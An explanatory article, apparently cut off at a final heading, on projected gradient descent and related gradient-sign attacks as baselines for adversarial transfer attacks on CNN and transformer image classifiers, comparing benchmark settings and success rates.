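# Projected gradient descent as the baseline for transfer attacks on convolutional and transformer image classifiers

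## What is a transfer attack, and how is its success measured?

A transfer attack tries to fool an image classifier with a picture prepared on a different classifier. The attacker has full access to one model, such as a network downloaded from a public repository, and uses it to find a small change to the pixels that makes this model give a wrong label. The attacker then submits the changed picture to a second model, whose internals the attacker cannot access. Sometimes the second model mislabels the picture too. How often this happens matters for the security of deployed systems and gives some indication of how similar the two networks are. Researchers who propose a new attack usually compare it with projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close variant. PGD changes the picture in many small steps, each meant to increase the first model's error.

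### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photo collection that most transfer studies use, has 1,000 labels. At the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, x is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable label.

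The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the network does on an image x whose true label is y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

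To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL. This is again a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, computes this gradient efficiently. Backpropagation requires the model's weights, so an attacker who can't access them has to compute the gradient on another model and hope that the result also works on the target.

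Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain how changes too small to notice can affect a classifier. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. With n values and an average weight of magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. For n = 150,528 and ε = 8/255, that is about 4,700 times the average weight magnitude, though no single value has changed by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size shifts the score by zero on average because the positive and negative changes cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same accumulation to occur.

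### The adversarial example and its budget

An adversarial example is an image that differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right, and that the classifier gets wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who searched for the smallest change, measured by its Euclidean length, that would move an image to a chosen wrong label. Most transfer studies now turn the problem round. They fix in advance how large the change may be and then make the loss as large as they can:

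maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x′ is the adversarial image, and ‖x′ − x‖∞, the maximum norm, is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, which papers give as a fraction of 255 because an ordinary digital image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The maximum norm does not limit how many values may change, so a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every one of the 150,528 values by up to 16 levels.

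The original argument for this norm, from Goodfellow and colleagues, was that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of the image format, which is 1/255. Current budgets are 8 or 16 times that. The argument for them is weaker: a person would still give the picture the same label and would barely notice the difference.

### Surrogate, victim and success rate

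The attacker computes the adversarial image on the surrogate model, also called the source or substitute model, and tests the finished image on the victim model, also called the target model. In a "targeted" attack, however, the target is one particular wrong label, such as "toaster" for a photo of a dog. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Nearly all comparisons with PGD concern untargeted attacks because targeted ones rarely transfer. When Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tried targeted attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, almost none of the images carried over to other models.

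A case is white-box when the surrogate and the victim are the same model, and black-box when they differ and the attacker computes the image without using the victim. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use "black-box" more broadly, to include attacks that send the victim many images and use its labels or scores to improve the next attempt. A transfer attack in the strict sense sends the victim nothing until the image is finished.

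*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has access to the victim's training data but does not know its architecture, its weights, or how it resizes and crops its input. With few exceptions, earlier studies made a comparable assumption, and in practice the attacker's model and the victim have usually both been trained on ImageNet. A classifier trained on private photographs would be harder to attack in this respect, and the standard figures do not cover that case.

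The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. For a set A of adversarial images, Wang and colleagues define it as

ASR = (number of images x′ in A with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of images in A)

where f is now the victim and y the true label of each image. An example from their benchmark makes the two cases concrete. They attacked 1,000 images on a ResNet-50 with I-FGSM, a near-twin of PGD. The ResNet-50 itself then misclassified 99.6% of them, which is the white-box case. A VGG-16 misclassified 36.5%, or 365 images, which is a black-box case. The formula leaves open which images belong in A, and papers differ on this.

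### Early observations of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples. They trained three small networks on handwritten digits, two on one half of the training images and the third on the other half. They then distorted test images just enough to make one network fail on all of them, and tested the other two networks on these images. Images made for the first network produced an error of 26.2% on a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, and 5.9% on a network with the same architecture trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same strength produced errors of 2.6% and 2.4%, respectively, so the transfer between networks trained on different halves was real but small.

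They also enlarged the distortions, from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while equally strong noise still gave less than 3%. Plausibly, the smallest change that fools the first model barely crosses its decision boundary, so a second model with a slightly different boundary is likely to be unaffected. A fixed limit on distortion suits transfer better because the attacker can use all of it.

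Three years later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, asked whether adversarial examples transfer only between neural networks. They arranged their results in a matrix with surrogates in the rows and victims in the columns, which puts the white-box cases on the diagonal. When they trained five neural networks on separate fifths of the digit images, adversarial images made for one network fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. Adversarial images also transferred between different methods, with a support vector machine misclassifying 91.43% of those made for a logistic regression model.

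In the same paper's better-known result, classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial inputs. But Papernot and colleagues had first sent each service 800 queries and trained their surrogate on the answers. These percentages therefore measure the success of query-based attacks and aren't comparable to the query-free transfer rates in later work.

### Four ways to process an image

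Current studies test on a mixed set of victim models, and four architectures appear repeatedly. Two are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum of the nearby values at each position, always using the same weights.

VGG is the plain version of this idea, with each layer receiving only the output of the one before it. VGG-16 passes the image through 13 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, and at five points it halves the width and height by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. Three fully connected layers then produce the label.

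ResNet adds skip connections, which carry the input x around each short block of layers and add it to the layers' output F(x), so the block outputs x + F(x). Yu and colleagues note that these connections are meant to keep the gradient from vanishing as it passes back through a deep network, because a vanishing gradient would make training fail. The gradient that an attacker computes for the pixels passes through the same connections.

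The other two architectures are transformers, which rely on attention. ViT, the vision transformer, cuts the image into fixed square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the network turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each attention layer then updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists for all patches, using weights that depend on the image's content. The first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image, whereas the first layer of a CNN combines only neighbouring pixels.

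In Swin, each patch attends only to patches in the same window. The version used by Yu and colleagues has windows of 7 × 7 patches and starts from much smaller patches, 4 × 4 pixels each. The next layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that information can pass between them. Between stages, the network merges neighbouring patches, which shrinks the patch grid from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7. This fine-to-coarse hierarchy resembles that of a CNN, although Swin uses attention inside each window.

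### Three benchmarks and their metrics

Comparisons between attacks are only as reliable as the set of models they use. Most of the systematic evidence comes from three large benchmarks, one of which is TA-Bench, by Li and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Images | Surrogates | Victims | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 5,000 | 7 | 18 | fooling rate |
| TA-Bench, Li and colleagues, 2023 | 5,000 | 10 | the same 10, and 15 more | victim accuracy |
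| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000 | mostly ResNet-50 | 8 standard, 5 defended | ASR |

Yu and colleagues use 18 victim models, which are four CNNs, seven transformers, four spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and three dynamic networks (which adapt the amount of computation to the image). All seven surrogates are among them. The ten main models of TA-Bench are five CNNs, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Wang and colleagues use four CNNs and four transformers as standard victims, but one of the CNNs is the ResNet-50 surrogate itself, so only seven are black-box cases. Their five defended victims include an adversarially trained model, which was trained on adversarial images to resist them, and systems designed to clean the image before classifying it.

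Yu and colleagues report the fooling rate Q/P, where P is the number of images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the victim. When every image fools the surrogate, the fooling rate equals the ASR on the same images. With PGD on a ResNet-50, all 5,000 images fooled the surrogate, so the fooling rate of 40.86% on VGG-16 corresponds to 2,043 images.

Li and colleagues report the share of adversarial images that the victim still classifies correctly. They preferred this because a reasonable ASR often requires clean images that every victim gets right, and that makes it awkward to add victims later. A low accuracy means a strong attack. Since TA-Bench uses only images that the victims classified correctly before the attack, the conversion is a subtraction. I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 left the other nine main models with an average accuracy of 87.79%, so the share of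 images that fooled them was

100% − 87.79% = 12.21%

The strongest combination of optimisation techniques in TA-Bench, also on a ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to 35.70%, which means a success rate of 64.30%. Subtracting accuracy from 100% puts the results on a common scale, but the tests are not equally hard because these TA-Bench figures are for a perturbation budget of 8/255, while the other two benchmarks allow 16/255.

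## What does PGD compute, and which variants share the name?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps to increase the loss, and after each step it pulls back any pixel value that has moved outside the perturbation budget. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the goal is usually to minimise a function. PGD descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascending on the loss.

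*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish the method, using it both to attack classifiers and to train them. Papers have since used the name PGD for attacks that start from different points and run for very different numbers of steps.

### The update rule

One step of the attack is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ]

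where xₜ is the image after t steps. The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, using the surrogate. The sign function then replaces each of the gradient's 150,528 entries with +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is exactly zero). Multiplying by the step size α means that every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, up or down. Finally, Π projects the result back onto the set of allowed images.

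Keeping only the sign of each gradient entry suits the maximum norm. Close to xₜ the loss is roughly linear, so the argument for linear models applies again, with the gradient in place of the weights, and the loss rises most when every pixel value moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient sign. A step along the raw gradient would mostly move the values with the largest gradient entries, although the budget allows all the others to move just as far. Mądry and colleagues used the sign partly because it makes the step size easier to choose.

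The projection returns the allowed image nearest to the proposed one. Under the maximum norm the allowed images form a box around the original x, so the attack can treat each value separately. Anything above xᵢ + ε becomes xᵢ + ε, and anything below xᵢ − ε becomes xᵢ − ε. The result must also be a valid image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, put both limits into one formula, on the pixel scale of 0 to 255:

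min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, x′ } }

Here x is the original value and x′ the proposed one. With ε = 16, a pixel value of 250 can rise only to 255, so the attacker has a smaller range of possible changes in very bright and very dark areas.

PGD in the strict sense starts by adding to each pixel value a random number drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. After T steps, the attacker keeps the image x_T.

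### An example with two pixels

Suppose PGD attacks an "image" of two pixel values, both 0.50 on a scale of 0 to 1, with ε = 0.06 and α = 0.03. Both values must then stay between 0.44 and 0.56. The random start is (0.52, 0.46), and the gradient has the signs (+, −) at the first step and (+, +) at the next two.

| Step | Gradient signs | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −) | (0.55, 0.43) | (0.55, 0.44) |
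| 2 | (+, +) | (0.58, 0.47) | (0.56, 0.47) |
| 3 | (+, +) | (0.59, 0.50) | (0.56, 0.50) |

The first pixel reaches its upper limit at step 2, and the third step doesn't change it. The second pixel goes down to its lower limit and then returns to its original value of 0.50. The final perturbation is therefore (+0.06, 0), which leaves half of the available change unused. A fourth step with the same signs would move the second pixel to 0.53.

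The sign for the second pixel changed because the attack recomputed the gradient after moving. An attacker who computed the gradient only once, with signs (+, −), would have pushed the second pixel down to 0.44 and left it there.

### FGSM and I-FGSM as special cases

That single large step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). PGD reduces to it when the attack starts at the clean image, takes one step (T = 1) and sets α = ε. The step then lands on the edge of the budget, and the projection only keeps the pixel values valid.

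One step is enough for some models. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation possible for logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum of the pixels into a probability. The gradient signs of such a model are the same at every point, so recomputing them doesn't improve the attack. With ε = 0.25, their model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

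In deep networks, the signs of the gradient change as the image moves, so a single step can be less effective than several. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on only 49.2% of the time, whereas the iterative version almost always succeeded at the same budget. The difference depends on the budget, ε. Mądry and colleagues observed that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images.

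The iterative version, I-FGSM, uses the PGD rule with many steps but starts at the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the "basic iterative method". They moved each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose this number heuristically, so that the image could reach the edge of the budget at a manageable cost. The random start is then the only formal difference between I-FGSM and PGD. (MI-FGSM, a common successor, replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones.)

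### Why PGD came to count as the strongest gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues were mainly interested in defence. They wanted to train a network whose loss stays low even on the worst image within the budget, and wrote this as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. With the network's weights θ fixed, it is the highest loss that any perturbation δ can cause within S, the set of perturbations the budget allows. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to minimize the average, written E, of these worst-case losses. A network with a near-zero value for the whole expression would resist every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

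This promise depends on how well the inner problem is solved. If PGD regularly missed much worse images, a network trained on its output would be safe only against PGD. This was a reasonable worry, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and an attack that climbs uphill stops at whichever one it reaches.

Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, using networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran 100,000 restarts for each of five images from each set. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. The final losses, however, were tightly clustered, and no run ended with a loss far above the rest.

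From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a universal "first-order adversary", since gradients are first-order information. Networks they trained against PGD also resisted other attacks, which supported the conjecture. On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of such a network from 87.3% to 45.8%, and 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss function reduced it to 46.8%.

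The conjecture is unproven, and they acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. Restarts also strengthened the attack somewhat. On MNIST, their robust network had 93.2% accuracy after one 40-step PGD run per image and 90.4% after 20 runs.

For transfer there is a larger gap in the argument. The clustering concerns the loss on the model under attack. If thousands of very different images all reach about the same loss on the surrogate, nothing follows about which of them will fool a second model. The paper's own CIFAR-10 results show how little the ranking on one model may mean for another. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the robust network directly, seven steps of PGD left it with 50.0% accuracy and FGSM with 56.1%. When they computed the images on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, PGD left 86.0% and FGSM 85.6%,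 so the advantage of PGD had disappeared. (In an earlier study, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones.)

Restarts are also less useful to a transfer attacker. Someone who tests their own network can run PGD 20 times and count the image as a success if any run works. A transfer attacker can't check the runs against the victim and has to choose among them by their effect on the surrogate, where they reach nearly equal losses.

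### How far the steps can reach

The ratio Tα/ε largely summarizes the settings of an iterative attack. If the gradient sign for a pixel value never changed and there were no projection, T steps of size α would move the value by Tα. The ratio is therefore the number of times the attack could cover the distance from the original value to the edge of the budget ε.

| Benchmark | Steps T | Step size α | Budget ε | α/ε | Tα/ε |
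|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 1.6/255 | 16/255 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 | 2/255 | 16/255 | 1/8 | 5 |
| Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) | 100 | 1/255 | 8/255 | 1/8 | 12.5 |

All three benchmarks use nearly the same step size relative to the budget, but their runs differ greatly in length. The older settings are near the low end. Their ratio of total step length to ε is 1.25 for the 20 steps Kurakin and colleagues used at ε = 16, and 1.75 for the seven steps of size 2 that Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8.

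At a ratio of 1, an attack from the clean image can use the full budget on a pixel value only if the gradient sign is the same at every step. Suppose the sign is positive at nine of the ten steps and flips to negative at the other one. Each step has a length of 0.1ε, so the value ends at

9 × 0.1ε − 1 × 0.1ε = 0.8ε

Each further step in the opposite direction reduces the total change by another 0.2ε, and a value with five positive and five negative steps ends where it began. The projection onto the budget has no effect, because no value can move further than ε. The total change to each value is ε times the average of its ten signs, so pixels with unstable signs change little.

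In longer runs, by contrast, if one step goes the wrong way, the next makes up for it. At a ratio of 5, with steps of ε/8, a pixel value has 40 steps and needs only eight to reach the edge. A single flip changes the final value only if it happens at the last step, which leaves the value at 0.875ε. Each time a value hits the edge, the projection also removes the effect of the path it took to get there, so later gradients have more influence on the result.

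Two attacks can therefore share a name and a nominal budget of 16/255 but produce perturbations of different average size. Readers cannot infer this difference from either the number of steps or the step size alone.

### One name for two attacks

In principle, the random start separates PGD from I-FGSM, but it made little difference to transfer in the best available comparison. Li and colleagues ran both attacks on each of the ten main models in TA-Bench and tested the images on the other nine. Averaged over all ten surrogates, the victims' accuracy was 91.84% under PGD and 91.58% under I-FGSM, a difference of 0.26 percentage points, or about 13 of the 5,000 images per victim.

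PGD was slightly weaker than I-FGSM on nine of the ten surrogates, all but Swin. The largest gap was on the ResNet-50, where PGD left accuracy at 88.36% and I-FGSM left it at 87.79%. When momentum was added to both, however, the version with the random start was stronger by 0.26 points, at 87.38% against 87.64%. It seems reasonable to treat the two attacks as equally strong in this setting.

TA-Bench has the longest runs of the three benchmarks, so its near-tie is not evidence about ten-step attacks at a ratio of 1. At TA-Bench's ratio of 12.5, a pixel value can cross its entire range six times, which gives the attack ample opportunity to undo a bad start. A ratio of 1 does not give it that opportunity. Suppose the gradient sign for a value is always positive. I-FGSM starts from the clean image and moves the value exactly to the upper edge of its range. PGD reaches that edge only if the random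 start was at or above the original value, which happens half the time. In the other half, it falls short by 0.5ε on average, so the mean final change is 0.75ε. A random start without extra steps could thus weaken the attack by using less of the budget. A ratio of 2 is enough to remove this shortfall for pixels with constant signs.

Most papers don't keep the names apart so carefully, and haven't since the name PGD was introduced. Mądry and colleagues presented their update rule as a multi-step version of FGSM that is "essentially" PGD, and credited it to Kurakin and colleagues. They mention the random start only in their account of the experiments. Yu and colleagues also describe PGD as the multi-step variant of FGSM, and their formula includes no random start. The loose naming usually does little harm, since the two attacks transfer about equally well in long runs. The starting point and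 the step ratio are more useful than the label for comparing two "PGD" figures.

### The objection to a fixed step size and a fixed loss

In the best-known criticism of PGD, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) argued that many defences looked strong only because PGD had failed against them. They attributed these failures partly to the step size and partly to the loss.

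A fixed step size doesn't guarantee convergence even on simple convex problems, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. PGD also doesn't adapt to how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps doesn't by itself indicate a strong attack.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, the first three come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. The update also includes a momentum term.

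When a network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost zero. Taking the sign makes tiny gradients usable, but computers round the smallest numbers to exactly zero, and the sign of zero gives PGD no direction. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on another group's CIFAR-10 network, where almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the network's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities, by a constant, PGD worked much better, although the network's predictions stayed the same.

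They proposed a loss that such rescaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack, their standard test for defences, combines Auto-PGD under both losses with two attacks of other kinds. In their evaluation of more than 50 defended models, it measured robust accuracy more than 10% below the reported figure for 13 of them.

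Of the two complaints, the one about the loss seems more important. With cross-entropy, the most successful fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% across 43 models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the new loss reduced it to 48.53%. The small gain from better steps fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues reasonably well. The larger gain from the new loss shows a limit of that conjecture, since maximizing cross-entropy isn't always the most reliable way to produce a wrong label.

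Little of this applies to ordinary transfer attacks. A transfer attacker never computes the victim's gradients, so vanishing gradients don't protect the victim. PGD also rarely fails on the surrogate. In the test by Yu and colleagues, it fooled the ResNet-50 with every image, so a better step size could not have raised its success rate there. Auto-PGD might still reach a higher loss on those images, but Croce and Hein designed and tested it for direct attacks on defended models, and a higher loss on the surrogate doesn't guarantee transfer.

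The objection becomes relevant when the surrogate itself is hard to fool. Some transfer methods use an adversarially trained surrogate, and a poor step size or loss could leave many images unable to fool even that model. If the white-box success rate on the surrogate is close to 100%, the weaknesses that Croce and Hein identified are unlikely to explain why the images fail on other models.

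## Why is PGD still the reference attack if it transfers poorly?

An attack can fool its surrogate almost every time and still transfer poorly. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and gave each attack a budget of 16/255. I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. One-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 half as often as I-FGSM did, but it fooled VGG-16 much more often.

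| Attack (success rate in %) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

FGSM beat I-FGSM on all seven standard black-box victims and all five defended ones, although its lead on the adversarially trained model was only 0.3 points. FGSM also fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled its own surrogate, probably because VGG-16 is easier to fool. The success rate also includes any images that a victim gets wrong without an attack. By these figures, PGD is an odd baseline for transfer, since even FGSM, the simpler method it grew out of, does better.

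### The overfitting account

The usual explanation for PGD's poor transfer is that its many steps overfit the perturbation to the surrogate, much as a model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly compares optimising the perturbation to training a model, and trying it on the victims to testing that model on new data.

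The surrogate's loss forms a surface over all possible images, with the loss as its height. Many classifiers share some of its slopes, because they have all learned that certain shapes and textures indicate a dog. Other slopes come from this network's particular weights. FGSM uses only the slope at the clean image, whereas I-FGSM recomputes the slope at each step and can end up climbing slopes that no other model has. By the tenth step the loss on the surrogate may be very high, partly because of pixel changes that have no effect on VGG-16.

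The idea that iterative attacks transfer poorly goes back to Kurakin and colleagues, who in 2016 tested transfer between four Inception networks, a family of CNNs. Two had the same architecture but different random initialisations, the third used another activation function, and the fourth was a newer version. Besides FGSM and I-FGSM, they ran an iterative attack that pushes the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The attack fooled the network it was run on more than 99% of the time, but only 9% to 15% of the successful images also fooled another network.

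From this they suggested that attacks that are stronger on the surrogate might transfer less well. They offered overfitting to the network's parameters as "one possible explanation" but did not study it further. Later authors have been less cautious. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* says that stronger attacks typically transfer less, and *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) says that FGSM and PGD overfit to the local curvature of the surrogate's loss.

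The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM in the 2016 experiments depends heavily on which images count. Kurakin and colleagues reported one set of figures only for images that had fooled the surrogate, and another for all 1,000 images. Averaging each set over the twelve pairs of different networks gives:

| Images counted | FGSM | I-FGSM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled the surrogate | 54% | 39% | 15 points |
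| All | 51% | 46% | 5 points |

The filter probably favours FGSM, which fails on many images even on the surrogate. The filter discards these images, so the remaining ones are likely to be easy to fool on any model. I-FGSM fools the surrogate on more images, so more of the difficult ones stay in its count. But filtering can't explain the 18-point gap on VGG-16 in the 2026 benchmark, because Wang and colleagues count every image.

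Unused budget may explain some of the poor transfer, but a rough comparison suggests it isn't the main cause. A ten-step I-FGSM run changes pixels with unstable gradient signs by less than FGSM does. If this were the main problem, longer runs should transfer much better, but the 40-step PGD of Yu and colleagues still fooled VGG-16 on only 40.86% of images. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

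### Momentum as a remedy

Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, looked for an iterative attack that keeps its strength on the surrogate without losing so much transfer. Their method, MI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient in the I-FGSM update with a running sum g of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ]

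The sum starts at zero. The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every step the same total weight, so a few steps with very large gradients can't dominate the sum. The decay factor μ sets how fast older gradients fade. At μ = 1, a common choice, they don't fade.

Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value is +3, −1, +2 and −1 over four steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it began. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM uses the running sum, which is 3, 2, 4 and 3, so it moves the value up at every step. A short reversal of the gradient no longer changes the direction, although a lasting one would. If short reversals mostly reflect peculiarities of the surrogate, the running sum averages those peculiarities out.

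In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, slightly above FGSM, and the attack still fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images. Some of this gain may again come from larger perturbations, since the sign of each pixel's update flips less often with momentum, so a ten-step run uses more of the budget. However, momentum also raised the average success rate of I-FGSM from 8.42% to 12.36% in TA-Bench, where the runs are long enough for most pixel values to reach the limit of the budget.

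This result counts against the simplest version of the overfitting account. MI-FGSM is at least as strong as I-FGSM on the surrogate and transfers much better, so strength on the surrogate cannot be what prevents transfer. Wang and colleagues even conclude that optimisation methods that converge faster tend to transfer better, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off between surrogate strength and transfer would predict.

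A more plausible version of the overfitting explanation is that PGD finds sharp maxima. Two images can have the same loss on the surrogate even though one lies on a narrow peak and the other on a broad plateau. The victim's loss surface is similar but not identical, and a small shift between the surfaces is enough for an image to miss a narrow peak. Many recent attacks are therefore designed to reach plateaus, and Wang and colleagues find that this tends to improve transfer. The explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but the evidence is indirect, because better transfer from flatter maxima doesn't prove that sharp maxima are why PGD transfers poorly.

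### The case for keeping PGD

One argument for PGD is that its failures are easy to interpret. When Yu and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 surrogate, every image fooled the surrogate and 2.34% fooled ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, so the other 97.66% failed to transfer. With FGSM in the 2026 benchmark, half of the images did not fool the surrogate, so a failure on the victim could mean that the attack had not worked on the surrogate either.

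This is a good reason to prefer PGD to FGSM, but not to MI-FGSM, which fooled the same ResNet-50 on 99.98% of images. It does favour PGD over some other successors, such as VMI, which also accounts for how the gradient varies around the current image. VMI fooled a ViT-B/16 surrogate on 95.14% of images, compared with 100% for PGD.

PGD is also what remains of many later attacks when their added component is switched off. MI-FGSM with μ = 0 is I-FGSM, because dividing a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs. Yu and colleagues write attacks that transform the image as

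xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(T(xₜ)), y)) ]

where T might be a random resizing. If T leaves the image unchanged, this is the PGD update. The difference between the two success rates then measures the effect of the transformation.

The comparison only works if nothing else has changed. Input diversity (DI), which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient, fooled VGG-16 on 71.0% of images in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. Their version includes momentum, so its lead over I-FGSM has two parts:

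71.0 − 36.5 = 34.5 = 21.4 (momentum) + 13.1 (input diversity)

Comparing this attack only with I-FGSM would make the whole 34.5-point gain look like the effect of input diversity. Even the split into 21.4 and 13.1 points depends on adding momentum first. Yu and colleagues, who describe DI as a change to PGD without momentum, report a rise on VGG-16 from 40.86% to 76.30%. The effects of the two components seem to overlap partly, so the fairest baseline for a component is the same attack without it.

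Jiang and Chen show why this matters. Their attack applies DI with probability p at each step, and at p = 0 it reduces to MI-FGSM. They compared p = 0 with p = 1 on four victims. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, DI raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, DI lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7%. A comparison with plain PGD could have hidden this loss, because any gain from momentum would have offset it.

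Some newer attacks cannot be reduced to PGD by removing a component. Generation-based attacks, for example, train a separate network to produce the perturbation, and removing that network leaves no attack at all. For these methods, PGD is just another attack to compare against.

A more practical argument for PGD is that it has few settings. Besides the budget, it needs only a starting point, a number of steps and a step size. The Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA) proposed by Zhang and colleagues also needs a momentum decay, a number of random samples per step, the radius for drawing them, a second radius and decay for steering them, and two weights for combining the gradients. Fewer settings give an author fewer ways to run the baseline badly, though the ratio of total step length to budget can still vary.

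PGD also used to be easier to implement than rival attacks, because it takes only a few lines of code and the rivals could be hard to reproduce. This advantage matters less now. For example, in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) took four of their five rival attacks unmodified from TransferAttack, the public code library of Wang and colleagues.

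### A link between tables

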